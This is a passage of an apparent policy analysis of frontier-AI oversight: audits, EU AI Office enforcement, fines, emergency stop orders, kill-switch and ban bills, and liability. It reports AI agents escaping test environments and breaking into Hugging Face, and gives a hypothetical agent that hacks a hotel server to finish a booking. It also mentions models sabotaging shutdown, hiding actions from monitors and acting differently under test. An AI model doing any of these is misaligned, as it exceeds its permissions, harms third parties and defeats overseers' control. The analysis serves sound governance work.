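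The accord contains no penalties. A company that never hired an auditor would be breaking a promise to the president, but it wouldn't be breaking the law. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. The Federal Trade Commission could probably act against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit, since that would be deceptive, but it couldn't easily punish one that just stopped doing audits.

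The accord also leaves the companies to work out what an audit involves. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore be hired to judge them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from strict qualifications, but the text does omit these points. The timetable is also a problem, because the companies are due to hire the auditor a month before their deadline for minimum standards on internal controls.

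### The EU AI Office's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a ladder. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, appoint outside experts, and request access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model.

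If a provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making them binding, much as it does in competition cases. This could produce improvements years before a court ruling would, or it could let a company off with vague assurances.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. Businesses that build on a model can file complaints, and a well-supported one can give the office grounds for an inquiry.

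The AI Office can judge adequacy as well as compliance, because it can examine the model and decide that the risk is too high. But it still relies heavily on what companies tell it. Three advocacy groups argue in an open letter that the act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify them, including claims about compute and test results (summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

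### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

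In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had replied by November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission had announced no proceedings as of December 6, and its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

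If proceedings open, the companies will probably argue that the act exempts research and that their models escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the act, worry that it doesn't cover research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that it applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Article 55 gives the Commission a reasonable argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its use. The argument is strongest against companies that already sell a systemic-risk model in Europe, as both of these do, and would be much weaker against a lab that had never released anything.

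The office can also struggle to get access to a model it has the legal right to examine. After the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos in June, the EU needed months to get access for testing. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. Europe's power to inspect American models therefore depends partly on the US government.

### Staff, money and expertise

CAISI has the smallest budget and the least stable leadership of the three main public bodies. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The US government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who heads the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

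The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center has also stopped publishing its safety findings, and Congress began asking why in August. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold unwelcome findings, which is harder to rule out because the center has published no safety findings since the summer.

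A bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding passed a House committee in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. A permanent legal basis would make the center harder to abolish or underfund, though it wouldn't by itself protect the center's findings from interference.

| Body | Resources | Expertise | Legal power over developers |
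|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff | Lawyers and technical staff, a scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser | Can compel documents and model access, and fines follow refusal |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Access to classified government knowledge, but no permanent director | None, since testing is voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ | Relies on cooperation |

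Britain's AI Security Institute attracts people who could work at the companies it tests, but it can't make those companies do anything. The EU's AI Office can compel companies but has less expertise. Its 125 staff have to cover a law that extends well beyond frontier models, and Christoph writes that the unit responsible for models with systemic risk is small. He cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Europe could use its powers better by paying for the sort of expertise Britain already has, and the two could share test results where companies allow it.

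### When the developer pays its auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which banned auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The White House Accord also relies on a board committee, but it doesn't require the committee to choose the auditor, limit what else auditors can sell to the company, or create a public body to inspect them.

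Amodei wants AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA delegates much of its checking, and it let Boeing employees do a large part of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators for the House transportation committee found conflicts of interest in the arrangement. Delegation wasn't the only cause of the crashes. The FAA delegated because it had too few engineers of its own, and an AI regulator, with far fewer staff, would be tempted to do the same.

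A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal would require a developer to have at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and would use a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

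The experiment, published in 2013, changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone achieved. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. A government that assigns evaluators could choose friendly or hostile ones for political reasons, which is a serious concern while the White House is drawing CAISI's officials closer.

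The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own IVOs, subject to licensing rules that the Commerce Department would have to write. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the department to assign IVOs from its licensed list, in rotation or by lot, for fixed terms. Random assignment would leave less room for favoritism by either side. This system would work only if there were enough competent evaluators, so the bill might have to phase it in.

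### Would the fines deter anyone?

A developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, or $68 billion a year at that rate, could be fined up to $2.04 billion under the EU's limit for model providers, which is 3 percent of worldwide turnover. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, less than eight minutes of that developer's revenue.

A fine deters a company if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that the developer skips a promised six-week safety review, and that releasing the new model early adds 5 percent, or about $390 million, to its revenue for those weeks. SB 53's fine would be far too small to deter this even if the company were certain to pay it. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would come to $42 million over six weeks for one violation, about a tenth of the gain. The EU's maximum fine would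 be enough if the company thought it had more than a 19 percent chance of paying it. Revenue overstates the gain because running a model costs money, but even if only half the added revenue were profit, the Californian and federal penalties would still be much too small.

The EU's advantage is smaller for a fast-growing company because the Commission calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue. If the same developer's revenue that year had been only $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, and the fine would deter the company only if it thought it had at least about a 65 percent chance of paying in full. The Commission also has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines would be below the maximum.

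Model providers that refuse to give information or access can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover, according to Mondaq's account of the act, which matches the text of Article 101. A provider therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate. Christoph puts the maximum at 1 percent, which would make it cheaper to hide evidence than to hand over proof of a serious breach, but Mondaq attributes that limit to a separate article on AI systems.

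Whether companies believe they will be fined matters more than the exact percentage. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, though Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. Fining an American AI company would also anger Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against US firms. American state attorneys general face less diplomatic pressure but can demand only trivial sums.

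Even a $2 billion fine might not deter a company that thought it was a few months from AGI. If it expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by building AGI first, it could simply pay the fine and continue, and only an order to stop would change its plans.

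## Can a government stop a dangerous model?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would let the commerce secretary order a company to stop work on a model. It is the most detailed American plan for halting a model, and also one of the narrowest. Other proposals go as far as a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Emergency orders

The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be present or impending and meet the usual threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model would have to help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An order could cover the whole model or only certain customers, uses or means of access.

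The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the department would have to share everything it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar.

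A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

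A developer could therefore lose a model for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. If the model brought in half of a leading company's current quarterly revenue of $17 billion, the developer would lose about $4.2 billion. That is a lot of power for one official, although 45 days is also a short time to settle a dispute about whether a model could help cause a pandemic.

Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million per day, about 5 percent of that company's daily revenue. The fine alone might not be enough to deter the company, but anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

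The bill's main weakness is its high threshold for government action. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the government would learn about many small incidents but could act only on the threat of very large ones. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known damage near $1 billion. To stop the models involved, the secretary would have had to argue that the next break-in might cause that much damage.

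Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause looks like a response to what the government did in June.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that a US company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards.

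Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that perfect resistance to such techniques isn't possible today, so the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

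The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law meant mainly for goods and technology with military uses. The law firm Mayer Brown found it novel that the department treated the model itself as a controlled technology and treated use of the model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

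The department lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let certain partners use Mythos. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

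The episode showed that a government can stop a model within hours if the developer runs it on its own servers. It also showed that a narrow order can affect far more people than intended, since a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some observers thought the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

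Section 8 would have required a written basis for the order, a hearing and an expiry date. It might not prevent a repeat, though, because it is the exclusive route only for action taken because of imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and a future secretary could give the same reason.

### Withdrawal from the European market

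Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It doesn't have to show that a disaster is imminent, and a withdrawal doesn't expire automatically. Providers can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The power is broader than Section 8 in those respects but covers less of what a developer does. It concerns a model's availability on the European market, so a company in California could withdraw the model from Europe but still sell it elsewhere and use it to write code for the next one. An American order can affect Europe much more than a European order can affect America, as the June shutdown showed. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

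### Approval before release

Under the American bill and the European act, a developer can sell a model until an official objects. Aircraft and drug manufacturers must convince a regulator before they can sell. Amodei's June 2026 proposal is closer to the aircraft approach, because it would let the government block or reverse a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts his proposal with a plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which an outside evaluator could not block anything.

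The detailed options in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) are milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because no official would have to approve each model. An agency would look for four faults: missing reports, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, an evaluator without enough time or access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. If it found one, it could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

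Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue to impose any penalty or barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The second restraint goes too far. Government testers have classified information about weapons that private evaluators don't, so they could recognize a danger that a private evaluator had missed and still be unable to stop the model from going on sale.

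The best argument for real licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has most of the evidence. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide because the maker's safety data were inadequate, though she couldn't prove that the drug was dangerous. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. If Kelsey had needed to show an imminent catastrophe, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States too.

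But Kelsey's agency could ask for trial evidence of a kind that AI regulators can't yet get. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has countless uses, developers keep changing it, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that mature methods for assessing AI risk could take decades, and that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. He proposed that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them. A licensing office would find it difficult to work this way because it needs a standard it can defend in court.

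Approval can also be slow. Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulation, and an AI model would be long obsolete by then. Nobody is proposing years of testing for AI, but reviews tend to get longer because regulators are blamed more for approving something disastrous than for delaying something useful.

Officials could also abuse the power to stop a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. A government can treat a license as a favor and withhold it, and the June episode makes that worry hard to dismiss.

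A government that approves a model still needs the power to stop it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, then had to ground it after two crashes.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release for now, but informal approval still exists. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, on the day the government partly released Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so at the government's request, and Altman wrote that the company didn't think the process was quite optimal. Companies in this position face the delay that comes with licensing without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

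### Is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, wants to release a new model. The model would be worth $20 million a day more to its users than existing models. Without further testing, there is some chance that it would contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion. A two-week test would catch 30 percent of dangerous models and a 90-day test would catch 50 percent, and Alder would fix any danger a test revealed. All these numbers are invented.

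A two-week delay costs $280 million, and a 90-day delay costs $1.8 billion. The expected harm avoided is the chance of disaster, times the share of dangerous models that the test catches, times $500 billion.

| Chance of disaster without testing | Harm avoided by two-week test | Harm avoided by 90-day test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $150 million | $250 million | Release now |
| 0.5% | $750 million | $1.25 billion | Two-week test |
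| 3% | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 90-day test |

The two-week test is worth its cost if the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 in 540. Extending it by 76 days costs another $1.52 billion and catches only another 20 percent of dangerous models, so the extension is worth it only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 in 66. A regulator might reasonably give every model a short test and keep long tests for models that look worrying.

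People who agreed on every other number could still choose any of the three policies, depending on how likely they thought a disaster was. Nobody can measure that likelihood, because no AI model has caused a disaster of this kind, whereas safety engineers can count crashes per million flights. Tests can show whether a model helps a tester make a pathogen, but not how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards, or whether the police would catch them first.

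The other numbers are uncertain too. A $5 trillion disaster would cut both thresholds to a tenth, while a test that caught almost nothing would never be worth the wait. Delay can also do harm that the example leaves out. During the June shutdown, organizations that defend critical infrastructure had to do without Mythos, a model good at finding the flaws that attackers use. Better tests would improve the result at almost any probability, so the arithmetic supports spending on them, but it doesn't settle whether to license models.

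### Waiting before the next model

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 focuses more on recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, than on release. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He also wants companies to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

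A fixed wait slows development more as development speeds up. If each generation took 180 days to build and needed the previous model's help from the first day, a 90-day wait would make the cycle half again as long. If automation cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

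A required wait between model generations works only if the law defines a new generation well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 48 days apart. If the wait applied only to much stronger models, a company could advance in small steps without ever triggering it, but applying it to every release would delay minor updates.

Anthropic now follows a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides where safety work ends and capability work begins, although the two often overlap. Making a model better at following instructions, for example, is arguably both. Embedded evaluators could check the records, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second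 Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is too slow. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

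Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original date. But Tech Trenches found the delay in the company's October 26 share prospectus, and thinks it was real because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Skeptics also see a sales pitch. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* pointed out that an earlier call for a pause, in June, came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares.

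Even taken at face value, the delay may gain little time. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But researchers can keep improving their methods while one training run is delayed, and other companies' schedules don't change. Six weeks is also far less than Amodei had hoped for. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

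Several companies would have to slow down together to gain that much time. American competition law may stop them from agreeing to this privately, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. This is the strongest argument for a legal waiting period over voluntary ones. Competition with China complicates the argument, and is one reason Amodei opposes a full pause.

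### Keeping a working off switch

A government order to stop a model works only if the company can carry it out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the entire system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

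The bill covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million to develop at market prices for cloud computing and that earn the company at least $500 million a year. Because cloud prices change, the cost test could be harder to apply than a count of computing operations, but it would adjust to those changes without a new law.

The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident." Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario," which is defined so loosely that it covers any model pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police might qualify. It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face incident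 would have, because the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

Lieu describes the power as one to slow down or, as a last resort, shut down a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The text sets a much lower bar, though it requires the action to be proportionate. It also directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one capability, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company may depend on the model. Companies might have to move such customers to a backup or an earlier version.

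Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could issue an order before any harm occurred, but only if a catastrophe was threatened. A Kill Switch order could be issued over a minor incident, but only after it happened. The Kill Switch bill also offers companies less protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

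### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence. The House bill defines this as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard. The sponsors' summary also covers systems that only match people.

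The bill would also pause work on less capable systems, those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems or release new ones. Afterward, each advanced model would need approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled.

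The pause has no fixed end. A president could prolong it by leaving jobs unfilled or end it quickly with weak rules. A ban on modifying existing models could also prevent developers from training away a newly discovered flaw, unless the bill allows repairs.

Still, the proposal has support inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely end in existential catastrophe. If he is right, a 90-day test makes little sense for a system that no test could show to be safe, and a ban is the cautious choice. If he is wrong, a ban would deprive the country of enormous benefits in medicine and science.

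The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control Congress. Congress will then consider it more favorably, though the Democrats haven't agreed on a policy.

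### Copies that nobody can recall

The June order worked because Mythos and Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, thousands of people could have kept running their own copies, and an order to the company would not have stopped them. It also would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

An order under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would apply to the banned model, modified versions of it, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a student in another country who had downloaded the weights a month earlier. The Kill Switch Act, as introduced, covers only companies that host a model for others, so a developer that only published the weights would have no duty to shut the model down. The secretary could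 widen the act's definitions each year, but no rule could give a developer the ability to shut down copies on other people's computers.

A government can stop an open-weight model only before its weights are published. The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for these models than for hosted ones, where a mistake can be reversed. A sensible law could let companies release hosted models freely after testing but require permission to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. This would burden the developers who share the most, and it would not cover weights published abroad. Anthropic's framework recommends investing in disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which would help wherever a dangerous model came from but take years to build.

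Internal use presents the opposite problem, since only the developer has the model and outsiders may not know that it exists. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, Section 8 covers internal use. But in the Hugging Face case, even a prompt report after the June 27 alert would have shown the commerce secretary only that some agents were acting strangely in a test, which is weak evidence for a finding of imminent catastrophe.

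Checking that a company has obeyed is also hard. Customers notice at once when a developer withdraws a public model, but a data center looks the same from outside whether or not the developer has stopped using a private one. The Kill Switch Act would have the government confirm a shutdown through audits, remote monitoring data or on-site inspection. Section 8 doesn't require confirmation, although the independent verification organizations that the bill requires for the very largest developers could look at those developers' records. Birch, the hypothetical lab with a very large model but no revenue, wouldn't have such an organization.

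## Who pays when an advanced AI system causes harm?

Liability law makes whoever is responsible for harm pay for it. Courts apply it after the harm occurs, but it also gives developers a reason to prevent accidents they expect to pay for. Suppose that Alder, a hypothetical developer, could spend $3 million on a safer test environment and avoid a 10 percent chance of a $50 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so the spending makes financial sense for Alder only if it would have to pay more than 60 percent of the damage.

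Liability has two advantages over the rules described so far. Officials don't have to work out in advance which precautions are worth taking, and there is no compute threshold, so Cedar, the hypothetical efficient lab that falls outside California's and New York's frontier laws, can still be sued. But liability gives labs less reason to take precautions when victims are less likely to win in court.

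### What a victim must prove

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent from Alder to book rooms. A small hotel's website blocks the agent, which then finds a leaked password online, enters the hotel's server and corrupts its booking records. Repairs and lost bookings cost the hotel $400,000. Neither Alder nor the agency told the agent to break in.

To prove negligence, the hotel would have to show that Alder owed it a duty of care, that Alder took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the loss. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* gives three reasons this is hard to prove. Nobody has settled what reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model involves, developers can't verify that a model is aligned, and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

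Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Weil, a law professor, argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. If they did, victims would need to prove only that their loss resulted from the danger that led courts to apply strict liability to AI.

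Product liability is a kind of strict liability for companies that sell defective products. The hotel would have to show that the agent was a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the damage. In many American states, proving a design defect means showing that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which reopens much of the argument about whether the company took reasonable care.

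| Claim | What the hotel must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Alder took too little care, and this caused the loss | No settled standard of care |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity's special danger caused the loss | Courts would have to extend the category to AI |
| US product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | Software may not count as a product, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss |
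| EU product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | Companies can't claim |

If a human employee of Alder had broken into the hotel's server to finish a job, Alder would have to pay, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. The doctrine doesn't apply to AI agents because they are neither employees nor legal persons. Extending it to them would help the hotel, though a court would have to decide whether the agent was working for Alder or for the travel agency. It would help less in the most alarming cases. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which must pay if its bouncer is too rough at the door but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By that logic, a developer would be liable for an agent that hacked to complete its task but could escape liability for one that pursued a goal of its own.

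California's AB 316, signed in 2025, stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). A plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case.

### Europe's new product law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers (Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026)). A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the damage can include medically recognized psychological harm, which the old directive didn't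 expressly cover.

The changes to the rules of evidence may matter more, since people harmed by AI rarely have access to the developer's records. Cutajar (2026), in *Defective By Design*, explains that once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. In Germany, courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

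The directive is much narrower than the phrase "strict liability for AI" suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury or for damage to property and data that they don't use exclusively for work. If Alder's agent had also wiped a guest's laptop, the guest could claim for lost family photos, but the hotel couldn't claim for its booking records. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a bad career tip from a chatbot as an example of harm the law doesn't cover. A manufacturer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. Developers whose models behave in ways their own engineers didn't expect will probably use this defense often, although member states have limited room to remove it.

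The directive would have done little for Hugging Face, because it is a company and the main attacker was a model that had never reached the market. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says a substantial update could bring them under the new one.

Some EU countries will probably be late in writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Jones Day found that only Hungary had adopted its law by June. Germany published its act in October, but Ireland hadn't released a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI should count as products, and expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

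In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped victims like the hotel. It would have made it easier to sue an AI company for fault by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during a broader retreat from regulation. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) links that retreat to deregulation in the United States. A business harmed by an AI agent in Europe must therefore rely on national fault rules, which differ between countries.

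### The American lawsuits

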